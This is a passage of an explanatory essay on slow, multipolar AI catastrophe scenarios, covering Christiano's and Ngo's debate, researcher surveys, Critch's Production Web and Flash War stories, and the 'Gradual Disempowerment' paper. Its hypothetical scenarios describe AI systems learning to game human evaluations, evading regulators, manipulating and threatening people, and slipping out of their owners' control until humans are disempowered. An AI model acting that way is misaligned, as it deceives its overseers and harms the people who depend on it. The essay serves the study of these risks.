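Christiano did not mention systems with a detailed understanding of the world until Part II, so some readers took Part I to be about "narrow" systems, which handle one kind of task, or "non-agentic" ones, which do not make plans to achieve goals. The AI researcher Richard Ngo read it this way in *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI* (2021) and was highly sceptical. He thought such an exceptional claim needed exceptional evidence, but found only half a blog post and Clarke's follow-up. He argued that new technology usually does more good than harm. For example, Google's search engine optimises for things that are easy to measure, and it has still given people much better access to information.

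Ngo's main argument was a dilemma, which the police example illustrates. To stop surveys and studies from revealing hidden crime, an AI system would have to plan months ahead against inventive opponents. It would be hard to train a narrow system to do that, because the feedback would arrive too late. A system that could do it would need to reason about as generally as a person. But people can follow vague instructions, so developers should be able to train such a system to pursue the vague goal of actually preventing crime. If it would instead learn the wrong goal and deceive them, then Part I describes the usual worry about misaligned agents rather than a separate danger. Ngo also expected millions of systems with simple goals to mostly cancel one another out.

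Christiano replied that he had not meant to say anything about narrowness or agency. He said the systems in Part I understand the world too, and people are the ones who work by trial and error. Because people do not understand what happens inside the systems, they have to choose between systems by results, and can choose well only where they can measure those results. He also agreed that AI might benefit people enormously, but argued that human reasoning, now almost the only thing steering the future, will have to share that role. Ngo then deleted the section from one version of his essay and marked it in the other as something he no longer fully endorsed.

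Christiano's reply to Ngo also changes the contrast between the two parts. He said that people get what they measure in Part I but not in Part II, and that he expected reality to be a mixture. The whimper and the bang could therefore come from equally capable machines that had learned to pursue different things.

Participants still disagreed about how an AI system's goals carry over from training to the real world. Ngo distinguished the cheap feedback used in training from the slower, more expensive checks of how well a system performs once in use. Another participant suggested that developers could spend 1,000 to 10,000 times as much on the later checks. Ngo argued that a system that had never trained on those checks would not learn to cheat them, and that thousands of researchers might study the most powerful systems for years.

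Christiano expected the difference to be smaller, because developers would design the training to produce systems that pass the later checks. In any case, he thought both kinds of feedback record how things look to people, which is not what people really care about. In his example, human judges score a system's work after a week during training and after a year in use, but what matters is how it would look after a century. He thought there was a significant chance that a system would do well by the one-year standard and still fail by the century standard.

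They also disagreed about what a system learns when people train it to follow instructions. Ngo thought it would more naturally learn to do what people ask, since it cannot fool anyone early in training. Christiano thought "do what they would rate highly" would fit the training at least as well. Neither had an experiment to settle this. Christiano put the chance of a good result, if people really tried, between about 25% and 75%, and admitted that his post had hardly explored this critical question.

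A participant in the same exchange asked why people could not keep working on alignment and replace the bad systems later. Christiano answered that change might accelerate so much that serious work would begin only five or ten years before the decisive period. People who then tried to replace the systems might fail openly, or they might think everything was fine because they could no longer perceive the world accurately or act on it. By then he thought the whimper might end abruptly, unless people were too disorganised to put up a fight. He considered such disorganisation fairly likely if there was a catastrophe at all. He added that his 2019 story was probably unrealistic in several ways.

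### How researchers rated the two parts

Earlier surveys had asked how likely an AI catastrophe was. According to *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* (2021), Müller and Bostrom questioned 550 people between 2012 and 2014 and got average answers of about 20% from those in more speculative fields and 7% from technical researchers. In *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Carlier, Clarke and Schuett asked instead what form a catastrophe would take. In August 2020 they wrote to 135 researchers, mostly at leading AI safety and governance organisations, and 75 (56%) replied.

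Respondents estimated the probability of each of five scenarios, and of "other scenarios", assuming that AI had caused an existential catastrophe. The five were the two parts of Christiano's post, a single superintelligence that takes over the world, a war made worse by AI, and deliberate misuse. The median estimate was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five and 20% for "other scenarios". The mean was 18% for Part I and 16% each for Part II and the single superintelligence.

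Respondents had to assume that AI had caused a catastrophe when they gave these shares. A researcher who thought AI had a 10% chance of causing one, and gave Part I the mean share, would put Part I's overall probability at 1.8%. The survey also defined Part I narrowly, as a permanent loss of "some influence over the future" without Part II or a single superintelligence also occurring. Christiano expected the two parts to happen together, so many of the futures he had in mind would count under Part II.

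Respondents disagreed strongly, even though the medians were similar. At least one person gave each scenario a probability of 70% or more, while 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three of the scenarios. The median respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett advised caution about the results, partly because the scenarios were not cleanly separate. The figures do show that in 2020 safety researchers as a group took the slow failure about as seriously as the sudden ones. However, the respondents were already worried about AI, and they answered before Critch published his account and Kulveit and colleagues published theirs.

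Nobody seems to have repeated the survey with the same scenarios. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a newer survey of AI experts, but still lists the lack of data on which scenarios experts find most plausible as a research gap. Other recent surveys ask about extinction and permanent disempowerment together. The research group AI Impacts asked about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and half the respondents gave a probability of 5% or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. In February 2026, the organisers of a meeting on existential risk asked attendees a similar question about the period up to 2100. The median of the 59 published answers was 25%, but some respondents commented that permanent disempowerment would not necessarily make the future bad.

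## Critch's 2021 stories of competition without a single culprit

Critch attributed slow failure mainly to competition between companies, whereas Christiano attributed it to the gap between what people want and what they can measure. Critch's stories also end with everyone dead, which Christiano's whimper does not require. In an earlier post, Critch had urged researchers to study settings with many people and many AI systems, but he had not described how such a setting could lead to extinction. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes scenarios in which it does.

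### A group walking to a restaurant

A robust agent-agnostic process, or RAAP, is a process among many agents that tends to run its course no matter which of them carries out each step. Critch's everyday example is a group of people walking to a restaurant.

The walk is robust because the group recovers from disturbances, so if something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because the roles do not belong to particular people. Whoever is in front tends to choose the route, and that person may change several times. A process can have one property without the other. A relay team is agent-agnostic in that its members can run the legs in almost any order, but it is not robust, because a dropped baton may lose the race. A business that survives every setback because its founder keeps rebuilding it is robust but not agent-agnostic, since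 its recovery depends on her being there.

Critch pointed out that it can be easier to persuade the whole group to eat somewhere else than to persuade one member to stay away. He thought AI might be similar. Aligning or shutting down one system or company might not stop a dangerous process, and might even be harder than changing the structure of society.

He therefore treated preventing harmful RAAPs as a problem of mechanism design, the study of how to set rules so that people pursuing their own ends produce a good result together. He also borrowed the sociological idea of a "field", a social arena whose structure explains people's behaviour better than their free choices do. He advised against treating a RAAP as an agent, which he thought would confuse more than it helped.

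Thomas Krendl Gilbert, whom Critch credited with input on the concept, later said that it applies where roles, such as producer and consumer, account for the major decisions better than particular agents do. To explain such a failure, one would need to know more than what particular firms did, including whether the market has monopolies, where regulation fits in, whether companies are likely to capture the regulators, and whether there are unions.

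### The Production Web

Critch's main story, the Production Web, comes in four versions. Version 1a goes as follows.

1. Competing technology companies sell software that studies a firm's cash flow, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can run their staff for them and even settle disputes.
2. Companies that do not automate their decisions begin to fall behind, so the software spreads through nearly every industry. It sometimes replaces chief executives.
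3. Mostly automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities trade more and more with one another, and with new manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. One of them develops software that can do engineering work, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, most of these companies' human workers have retired on generous terms.
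4. Banks run by people are too slow for the companies, which switch to digital currencies. Regulators lose the paper trail and can learn little from audits.
5. Goods become plentiful and very cheap. Even the companies' own board members cannot tell whether the companies are serving people or only appeasing them. The courts offer no help, because antitrust law asks whether consumers are worse off, and consumers are doing well.
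6. People finally agree that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival. By then, the companies' facilities are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies no longer have to appease anyone, and they gradually use up or destroy arable land, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen, which people need and machines do not.

Critch loosely described each company's objective as "maximizing production" in its industry. More exactly, the objective is whatever a large, opaque network of parameters encoded after developers tuned it for productive business practices.

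The fifth stage is close to Christiano's story, in which people also grow richer while losing track of what their institutions are doing. But better measurement alone would not save Critch's characters, because even if a board understood exactly what was happening, its company would still lose business if it slowed down and its competitors did not.

### What the other versions change

The other three versions change who does what, and when.

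| Version | Work automated first | Banks and governments | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Management | Companies bypass the banks, and regulators lose track | Years |
| 1b | Software engineering | As in 1a | Years |
| 1c | Management | Some banks automate, and governments demand detailed reports | Years |
| 1d | Bargaining | Governments are slow to oppose companies that seem to benefit everyone | Self-multiplying factories by the start of the second year |

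In version 1b, engineers automate their own jobs with a coding assistant, and software that makes management decisions comes later. The result is the same in either order, because companies gain from automating both kinds of work.

The authorities have a better chance in Version 1c, where automated banks keep up with the companies' transactions and governments require the companies to explain how their spending will benefit society. But some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then have to follow or lose importance. When citizens ask for a shutdown, their governments see no way to do it without a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

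In version 1d, a company releases free software for automated bargaining to promote its new digital currency. Developers use it to build "decentralized autonomous organizations" (DAOs), businesses that run as software and make deals by themselves. There are five after a month and dozens after two. By day 150, they have arrangements with almost every major company. One DAO builds free solar-powered houses, at first 10,000 a day and later 100,000, and gives some homeowners cars and yachts so they will not press for regulation. Early in the second year, three DAOs begin covering the Earth with factories that build more factories, each producing five more a day until its materials run out. At that rate, with unlimited materials, one factory would become about 60 million in ten days.

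The four versions differ in the order of automation, the behaviour of banks and the speed of events, but they all end the same way, and nobody limits competition in time in any of them. Critch wrote the endings, so the stories illustrate the claim that the outcome is robust to these changes but do not test it. Version 1c is the most informative because it includes a serious attempt at regulation and explains why it fails. Critch suggested that readers who find the stories easy to imagine probably do so because they find the market forces behind them realistic.

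Version 1d is a weaker example of a disaster without a culprit. Its organisations run anonymous news sites that release true information to weaken other companies' bargaining positions. Autonomous armed drones visit some heads of state to encourage them to accept a nuclear disarmament deal. No single organisation causes the disaster, but several deliberately manipulate or threaten people, which makes them look more like the influence-seeking systems in Part II of Christiano's post.

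### Competitive pressure as a control loop

Critch argued that a robust process probably has some kind of control loop that keeps it going. A thermostat, for example, turns the heating on when a room gets too cold and off when it gets too warm. In the Production Web, competition has a similar effect. If three companies out of ten refuse to automate, they lose their customers to the other seven, and the economy ends up about as automated as if all ten had agreed.

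This loop differs from the one that keeps the walkers together. A straggler catches up because he wants to eat with the others, whereas a company that falls behind may go out of business. The process in the Production Web can continue without anyone wanting the outcome.

Critch valued control loops because they allow predictions without much detail. Someone who has identified the competitive pressure can expect machines to replace people without knowing which jobs will go first. Identifying the pressure also gives people something to act on besides particular companies. The predictions depend on the pressure being strong, and one reader who admired the post thought this assumption was its weak point. The reader argued that large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may turn against those that automate, but expected that more detailed scenarios could deal with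 most of these factors. Even if such factors only slowed the process, governments would have more time to act than they do in the stories.

Some RAAPs are useful. Critch endorsed Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield's proposal for market-like competition to find ways of regulating AI, which he saw as an attempt to create a process to protect society. He also thought AI developers should learn from high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carrier crews, which run dangerous operations with very few accidents. These organisations also depend on processes and control loops among many people.

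### Two explanations and two remedies

Critch considers two explanations of the ending of his Production Web story correct. In the agent-focused explanation, many agents together destroyed humanity. Each played a significant part, but none was primarily responsible. In the agent-agnostic explanation, pressure to increase production led to processes that gradually excluded people from controlling the world and then from existing. He compared the two explanations to chemistry and biology, which describe the same human body without contradicting each other.

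Each explanation suggests a different remedy. The agent-focused remedy is to ensure that every agent has strong enough preferences against the marginalisation and extinction of humanity. Management software built this way would refuse a profitable deal that ruined a region's drinking water. The agent-agnostic remedy is to reduce competitive pressure and help companies deal with one another more cooperatively. For example, an industry could agree on which decisions people must continue to make, so that no company loses business by keeping people in charge.

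Critch thought both kinds of remedy were valuable and arguably necessary. He said more work was needed to establish how much competitive pressure is tolerable in a given industry, and what evidence would convince the people involved that a new arrangement was more cooperative than the old one. In the comments, Christiano, the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy and Carl Shulman argued with him over whether well-aligned AI would be enough and whether competition is as powerful as he assumed.

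Critch also worried that too few people could work on the second remedy. Almost no researchers thought in technical terms about both existential risk from AI and group processes. Many of those who study group processes work on multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several AI systems learn by trial and error in a shared environment and may form alliances or exhaust a common resource. Critch thought this field was a promising place to begin.

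### The Flash War

Critch used a second story, the Flash War, to show that a RAAP need not be slow or economic. Two countries each develop AI to monitor the other's weapons and deter an attack. In one version, each country sets its system to respond to an apparent attack by automatically annihilating the enemy and its allies. A system malfunctions, and the war that follows kills everyone. In the other version, people watch the system's output and have public instructions to retaliate in the same way. The system gives them false information, and the result is the same.

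The versions differ in who decides to retaliate. In both, each country deters a major threat with a major threat of its own. Critch agreed that one could also call the war an accident, and that more reliable detection would make it less likely. But a malfunction leads to extinction only because the countries distrust each other and have no way to de-escalate. Reducing errors and distrust are therefore complementary ways to prevent the war.

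Critch did not say what control loop keeps the deterrence in place. Perhaps a country that gives up its threat becomes easier to attack, so neither side dares to disarm first. He thought a flash war might be more likely than a slow one to cause extinction, because a slow war leaves more chances to make peace. But he could imagine a long war in which both sides reluctantly keep building deadlier robots until nobody is left.

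### Ascended economies, Moloch and structural risk

Critch listed earlier work that had looked beyond individual agents. The closest to the Production Web is *Ascended Economy?* (2016), in which the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, writing on his blog Slate Star Codex, imagined economic activity gradually losing all connection to human control. He said the idea was "inspired by" the philosopher Nick Land, though he was not sure he had understood Land correctly.

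Alexander's example is a company that makes batteries for electric cars. It exists mainly to make a profit, but it also depends on people who have other aims. The company then replaces its inventor with an algorithm that optimises battery design, its employees with robots and its chief executive with superintelligent software. Alexander says each step is good for profit but weakens the company's connection to anything outside the economy. Critch's company loses its human staff in much the same way. Critch said he wanted to draw attention to market forces and to how little it matters which agent carries out which step.

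Critch mentioned Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch" (2014) separately because it does not discuss AI directly. In it, Alexander asks who keeps a system going if everyone hates it, and answers "Moloch", the name of an ancient god associated with child sacrifice. He used the name for situations that nobody wants and nobody can leave. Several of Critch's colleagues thought of the essay when he described the Production Web to them.

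Critch also credited Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe with the concept of structural risk, which is risk that comes from how agents relate to one another. The distrust in the Flash War is an example. He thought the two had paid too little attention to the control loops that make such situations last. He also listed as a precedent the "race to the bottom", in which any AI company that keeps its safety standards falls behind. He noted later research suggesting that competition can also raise standards or settle somewhere in the middle, depending on the industry. The same kind of competition might therefore have different results elsewhere, which limits how far one can generalise from the Production Web.

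### What became of the concept

Readers disagreed about the post's importance. One wrote that they had made everyone they mentored in alignment research study it, because it shows that catastrophe does not require an agent that takes over the world. Another agreed that the post demonstrates problems unrelated to agency, but thought the biggest problems concern agency and called it a distraction from them.

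In *TASRA*, Critch and Stuart Russell (2023) sorted large-scale harms from AI into six types according to who is accountable for them. They placed the Production Web under "diffusion of responsibility", the type in which no single institution is mainly accountable for the technology. Their real example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. The crash shows that software from separate companies can cause great harm that none of them planned, though people were able to reverse the damage, which they cannot do in the Production Web.

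The 2023 version changes the companies' objective to a mixture of profitability, size, market share and social status, which their software learned by imitating human business leaders. It also makes the ending less certain. As vital resources run down, people have to agree on when and how to stop the companies by force. At best, they succeed and face decades of economic disruption and possibly famine. At worst, they go to war with the companies or die before they can organise a defence.

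Critch and Russell also described more clearly how the web forms. Automation makes companies faster, and fast companies prefer to trade with others that can keep up, so automated companies increasingly deal with one another. Once these companies can supply all their own needs, they have no commercial reason to protect people. To explain why people might not be able to withdraw, Critch and Russell gave the example of ants that feed on acacia trees, eventually lose the ability to digest anything else, and then have to protect the trees to survive.

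Most of their proposals follow the agent-agnostic approach. They wanted governments to regulate algorithms much as they regulate food and drugs, and one or more institutions to monitor how algorithms affect the world as a whole. Those institutions would check whether humanity could still shut down or redirect the automated part of the economy. They argued that auditing individual companies would not be enough, because each might look harmless on its own.

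*The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, a March 2026 post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), summarises Critch's Production Web and proposes a cruder version. Its AI systems are only slightly more capable than people, and their goals may be recognisably bad. People still fail to stop them, perhaps because a ministry orders a laboratory to turn off its safety filters, or because a company will not accept a 2% increase in costs. These failures are mostly due to incompetence. The Production Web is more worrying in one way, because even competent managers and regulators would lose out if they slowed down alone.

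Other recent research shares Critch's concern without depending on his stories. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) found that most safety work still dealt with a single system, although a growing number of proposals for safer AI involve several. It warns that systems that adapt to one another can produce dangerous feedback loops. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) separates the risks of one agent using tools from those that arise when agents influence one another, and argues that individually aligned agents can take part in harmful collective behaviour. Critch makes the same general point, but the paper's argument does not establish that such behaviour would escalate as far as it does in the Production Web.

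*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), used the older term "structural risks" for harms that nobody could have prevented just by changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment or safety controls. Dafoe, who had helped to introduce the term, was a co-author. The paper cited Critch alongside Kulveit and colleagues on the possibility that AI will take over more and more political and economic responsibilities until humanity gradually loses control. It left structural risks out of its plan because addressing them often requires new norms or institutions, which an AI developer cannot easily create. It also defined them as developing slowly enough that, in principle, there is plenty of time to respond. The slower versions of the Production Web fit that definition, but the Flash War does not.

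## The 2025 argument that institutions will stop needing people

In Critch's Production Web, companies lose their commercial reason to protect people once the companies can supply all their own needs. In a January 2025 paper, Jan Kulveit of Charles University in Prague, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud made a similar argument about the economy, culture and the state. They argued that all three have served people fairly well because they needed people to run, and that AI could end this dependence. In the future they described, no AI system has to deceive anyone or plan a takeover, and AI can improve in small steps.

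### The six claims

The argument has six claims, which use "aligned" in the paper's broad sense, for institutions as well as software.

| Claim | Kind of step |
|---|---|
| 1. Economies, governments and similar systems are fairly well aligned with people, but nothing guarantees this. | Empirical, about the present |
| 2. People keep them aligned explicitly, through acts such as voting, and implicitly, because the systems depend on human labour and thought. | Empirical, about causes |
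| 3. If the systems depend less on people, both kinds of alignment weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want. | Inference from claim 2 |
| 4. Where the systems already reward results that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively. | Empirical about existing rewards, a prediction about AI |
| 5. The systems influence one another, so misalignment in one can make the others worse. | Empirical about the influence, an inference about the harm |
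| 6. If the systems go wrong together, people will probably lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and perhaps to stay alive. This would be an existential catastrophe. | Inference, plus a value judgement |

None of the six claims is that AI will replace people, and the third, on which the rest of the argument depends, begins with "if". Someone could therefore accept all six and still think the catastrophe unlikely. "Gradual Disempowerment" argues separately that AI will replace people, because it will become better and cheaper than them at almost everything and competition will force institutions to use it.

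The first claim is modest, since the authors did not say that present institutions are just or satisfy everyone. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, defended the claim in its profile of the problem by pointing out that humanity has become more numerous, richer and longer-lived despite wars and pollution. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the paper's conclusion but thought even this claim was generous. He thought institutions often serve people terribly, and can keep doing so because modern societies produce enough to cover the waste.

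### Explicit and implicit alignment

People use explicit alignment when they deliberately try to steer an institution, for example by voting, striking, boycotting a company, giving to charity or refusing to work in an industry they disapprove of. Implicit alignment requires no such intention. A factory owner who cares nothing for the workers still has to pay them enough to eat and come back the next day. Most buying and selling is also implicit, because people who buy bread influence the economy without trying to.

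The two kinds of alignment are connected. A strike is a deliberate act, but it works only because the employer needs the strikers. If machines can do the workers' jobs, the workers can still walk out, but the employer doesn't have to negotiate with them. The third claim is therefore that both kinds of alignment would weaken.

Kulveit and colleagues wrote that people easily overlook implicit alignment because they have never seen a society without it. For the same reason, nobody can test the second claim directly, so the paper drew on history. States have seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide, but they have always depended on people, which left people with some influence. Systems that could not meet basic human needs eventually collapsed.

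In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud said that Western states have treated people well for the last 200 or 300 years because the states needed them, and because freedom and private property turned out to produce the most growth. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that liberal democracy is a recent exception that probably appeared around the time of the Industrial Revolution and spread as more work required education.

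The second half of Duvenaud's explanation, that free and educated people produce more than oppressed ones, is as important as the first. Medieval lords needed their peasants and still gave them very little, and North Korea, which Duvenaud also mentioned, needs its workers today. Being needed seems to guarantee little more than survival, and good treatment appears to depend on this further condition. If so, it is quite fragile, as the authors feared. But political movements and moral ideas may also have won people some of their rights, and those protections could outlast the need for human labour.

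### The economy

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP. About 60% of GDP pays for labour, a share that has stayed stable for over a century. The two figures can't be added together, because one measures what people buy and the other what they earn in the same economy. *Gradual Disempowerment* uses them to show that the economy consists mainly of people producing things for other people. Someone in a rich country can buy a coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas find it worthwhile to supply one, and can pay for it mainly because other people pay for that person's work.

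If AI does the work instead of people, most income no longer goes to workers. Unless someone replaces the lost income, workers have less to spend, and companies have less reason to produce what workers want. People therefore lose influence both as producers and as consumers. AI may also take over decisions about hiring, investment and suppliers, and it already helps choose which products consumers see.

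Earlier machines did not have this effect because they automated narrow tasks and left people to move into more complex work. A calculator does arithmetic, but someone still has to know which sum to do. The authors followed the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz in arguing that AI could eventually do both, which would leave no more complex work to move into. They gave four reasons why companies would adopt it:

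- Competitive pressure: as in the Production Web, companies that keep people in charge fall behind.
- Ease of copying: a human expert takes years to train, whereas another copy of an AI system costs only computing power and can work without rest.
- Gaps in regulation: employers have to deal with minimum wages, safety standards and social security contributions, and few comparable rules apply to AI.
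- Falling investment in people: once a job looks likely to disappear, students stop training for it and employers stop teaching it. This makes AI more necessary before it can even do the whole job.

Many economists would object that there is always more useful work to do, and that people could still find jobs at some wage even if machines were better at everything. Duvenaud accepted the principle but thought the trouble of employing people could outweigh the benefit. He gave the example of 12-year-olds, whom few businesses would want to hire even at a dollar an hour. He expected people to see adult workers in much the same way one day, and to think a hospital irresponsible if it let a human surgeon operate. Wiblin thought mass unemployment might be a long way off, but that machines would eventually cost less than the food a worker needs. Their argument is about the eventual outcome, so data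 on jobs today provide little evidence for or against it.

The early stages may look like success. In 80,000 Hours' version, a financial firm's AI outperforms human traders, so its competitors buy AI too. Later, a company's board tries to overrule its AI and the share price plummets, because the AI had the better business strategy. People begin to notice only afterwards that the systems are pursuing measures of success that do not quite match what is good for humans. This last stage resembles Christiano's story about proxies.

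Kulveit and colleagues distinguished two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people keep considerable wealth but have a shrinking share of economic influence. They might live on dividends, government payments or a universal basic income. The economy would seem to thrive while almost all its activity went into computing facilities and calculations that no human understands or needs. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet even basic needs, even though the economy is rich on paper. Bostrom made a similar distinction between hobbyists who lose only their share and hobbyists who die out.

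An example with invented numbers shows how one outcome can turn into the other. Suppose people receive 80 of an economy's total income of 100. The economy then grows to 2,000 and people's income doubles to 160. Their share has fallen from 80% to 8%, but they can buy twice as much. Now suppose that AI companies bid for the same land, energy and raw materials, and the prices of food, housing and heating rise tenfold. People still receive 160, but it buys only as much food, housing and heating as 16 did before.

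"Gradual Disempowerment" describes rising prices for scarce resources as one route to absolute disempowerment and neglect as another. If people account for only a tiny part of total spending, companies may stop maintaining the supply chains that human life depends on, because other customers are more profitable.

In the example, the other 92% would today go to the people who own the companies. The paper notes that most of the existing debate was about power passing to a small group of humans. It argues that power might instead pass to AI systems, because AI would work too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to supervise. It cites Christiano on this point, and Alexander's essay on the ascended economy for the possibility that some AI systems might effectively own themselves.

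Mowshowitz thought this step was important enough to be a seventh claim. He wrote that AI systems will increasingly act without real control by their owners, because owners who insist on control will lose to those who do not. Without a premise like this, the economic argument shows only that workers would lose influence to shareholders, not that humanity as a whole would lose influence to machines.

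### Culture

In the interview, Duvenaud credited Kulveit with developing the argument about culture. People copy ideas, customs and norms from one another, and an idea can spread without benefiting the people who hold it. In the past this had a limit, because a group with sufficiently harmful customs would shrink, adopt its neighbours' customs or fall to a stronger group. Duvenaud's example was the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that, in his description, believed in no violence and no sex. He thought this check had already weakened, because people are richer and increasingly share one global culture.

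The Cathars are an awkward example of culture serving people, since a crusade destroyed them. The check favours groups that survive, and a group can survive by being cruel to its own members or to others. Even so, every culture until now has had to be one that people could live in and pass on.

AI could remove that requirement. Once AI systems produce culture and communicate with one another, a norm could develop and spread largely without people. Duvenaud thought such a norm might even work against people. People would also get more of their own culture from AI. Wiblin said he was getting close to spending half his office time interacting with AI. Duvenaud said that people who once fought over the wording of Wikipedia articles now care more about how ChatGPT presents a controversial topic.

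The Decoder's news report on the paper listed three reasons the authors gave for expecting culture to change quickly: AI-made content and companionship are plentiful, each new user makes them more attractive to others, and societies lack "cultural antibodies", meaning defences against AI's effects on culture. Cultural disempowerment can be relative, where human culture may flourish but becomes marginal, or absolute, where culture changes too fast for people to understand or influence it.

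Duvenaud used short online videos to show why AI that obeys its users might not help. Viewers regret the hours they spend watching, and creators know they are making clickbait, but any creator who switches to long educational videos loses viewers. If every creator had a perfectly obedient AI, the market would still reward clickbait, and the AI would be better at making it. This is an example of the fourth claim, in which AI responds more effectively to a bad incentive that already exists.

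Researchers have begun to study the cultural argument with data. In July 2025, four of the paper's authors organised a workshop where Tianyi Qiu of Peking University presented empirical work on feedback between AI and its users. Duvenaud explained in *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* (2025) that what a language model writes influences what people write, which in turn influences the model, and that this loop can lock in a particular belief, value or practice. Such a loop could preserve a good belief as easily as a bad one, so it is evidence that people could lose control over cultural change, but not that the result would be harmful.

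### States

Citizens influence a state by voting and, less obviously, because it needs them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues argued that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens. They compared such a state to rentier states, whose governments get most of their income from resources such as oil.

Norway is a partial counterexample, because it has remained a democracy despite its oil wealth. But it was a democracy before it found oil, and it still needs its people to work. Norway's case suggests that strong institutions can survive easy money, which is a milder test than the one the paper describes.

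According to The Decoder's summary, three motives would push states to replace people: rivalry with other states, more efficient administration and greater control. In the relative form of this outcome, the state seems to work well while its citizens lose influence over it. In the absolute form, the state exists to preserve its own power and no longer serves people at all.

Duvenaud argued that, from the state's point of view, an unemployed citizen at best makes no trouble. But someone who lives only on a universal basic income can get richer only by persuading the government to pay more to people like them, so many citizens might become full-time activists. He thought this would make politics less stable and leave governments that did not restrain their citizens in some way at the mercy of whichever group was winning at the time.

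Mowshowitz put more weight on ordinary people's ability to resist physically than on the link between taxation and representation. He did not think that link was crucial, since ordinary people have little influence even now. Every dictator so far has needed people to work and fight, and has had to worry about rebellion if he went too far. An automated economy and army would remove that worry. Mowshowitz's version of the argument does not depend on how states raise money, so examples like Norway do not count against it.

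The July 2025 workshop also included two opposing talks on whether competition makes states treat people worse. Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, presented work with Allan Dafoe arguing that competitive pressure sometimes forces states to treat their own citizens badly. Liam Patell of the research organisation GovAI replied with a game-theoretic model. With only two states, the model has an equilibrium, a situation that neither side gains by leaving, in which citizens' welfare is maintained. This means that rivalry between states need not lead them to neglect their citizens, though it does not show that two states would reach that equilibrium or what would happen with more of them.

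Duvenaud thought people would most likely lose influence slowly until much of the military was automated or citizens had few connections left to the state, and that something sudden, such as a coup, would follow. The paper's point was that people could end up in a similar position even if nothing sudden happened. Christiano had also come to think that the slow failure he had described might end abruptly.

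### How one system defeats a remedy in another

People who saw their economic power shrinking could turn to the state and to public opinion for help. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that this probably wouldn't work, mainly because the economy influences the state and public opinion too.

Suppose AI companies have replaced most workers in an industry, and voters ask for a tax on the companies' profits to support those who lost their jobs. The companies have a strong interest in stopping the tax, and they can spend the money they used to pay those workers on lobbying and on persuading the public that the tax would hurt everyone. If they succeed, they keep the profits and have more to spend on the next dispute. The 2025 paper describes the general pattern, in which companies use their growing economic power to shape policy and opinion, which increases that power further.

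Governments can also obstruct a remedy. AI could give them unprecedented influence over what people believe and do, which would make it harder for citizens to organise. Duvenaud worried that governments and companies would not let the public have AI that was fully on its side. A government has good reason to stop AI from helping anyone build a bomb, but it also has a reason to stop AI from organising a very effective protest. Officials might then have AI that does whatever they ask, while everyone else has a restricted version.

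Democracies have often used one system to repair failures in another, for instance by using elections to regulate monopolies. Kulveit and colleagues argued that AI would weaken all the systems at the same time, leaving none strong enough to repair the others. Timing is therefore critical. The same connections between the systems allow voters to restrain companies while votes still have influence, and the fifth claim does not specify which influence will be stronger at the start.

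### What the authors proposed

"Gradual Disempowerment" proposes four kinds of response. The first is to track how much influence people and AI each have over the economy, culture and politics, to give some warning. The second is to limit AI's influence. Governments could tax AI-generated revenue progressively, require human oversight of important decisions and restrict AI ownership of assets, and societies could develop norms against AI acting too autonomously.

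The third response was to strengthen people's own influence. This included faster and more representative democratic procedures, and a requirement that AI systems and their output remain understandable to humans. It also included AI delegates that would argue faithfully for a person's interests and be quick enough to keep up with other AI. The last response was research on "ecosystem alignment", or how to keep a society of people and machines in line with human values when every part of it affects the others.

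Mowshowitz supported most of these ideas but did not think they would be enough. People who measure the problem would still have to work out what to do about a bad result. A company could disguise its AI's income as a person's, or pay someone to approve whatever the AI decides. Human overseers who cannot follow a decision, and who know they are slowing everything down, will probably not object to much. Countries with strict rules would also have to compete with countries without them, which is how regulation fails in one version of Critch's Production Web.

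Most of the proposed limits on AI require a state that still answers to its citizens, and "Gradual Disempowerment" expects AI to weaken this accountability. A tax on AI revenue would also give AI companies something to lobby against. The proposals are therefore much more promising as early precautions than as remedies after accountability has weakened.

"Gradual Disempowerment" states that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process it describes, and that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough. It adds that nobody has a convincing picture of how very capable AI could become part of society while people keep meaningful influence, so it is not even clear what a plan should aim for.

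### Publication and early responses

In July 2025 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences, published a shorter version of the paper as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. The new title asserts that humanity faces the risk, whereas the original named a concept and described it as a source of systemic risks. The abstract changed little, and a summary for general readers on the conference's website repeats that no one has a plausible plan. A position paper argues for a view and need not present new results, so its acceptance means that reviewers found the argument worth discussing but does not add evidence that the argument is right.

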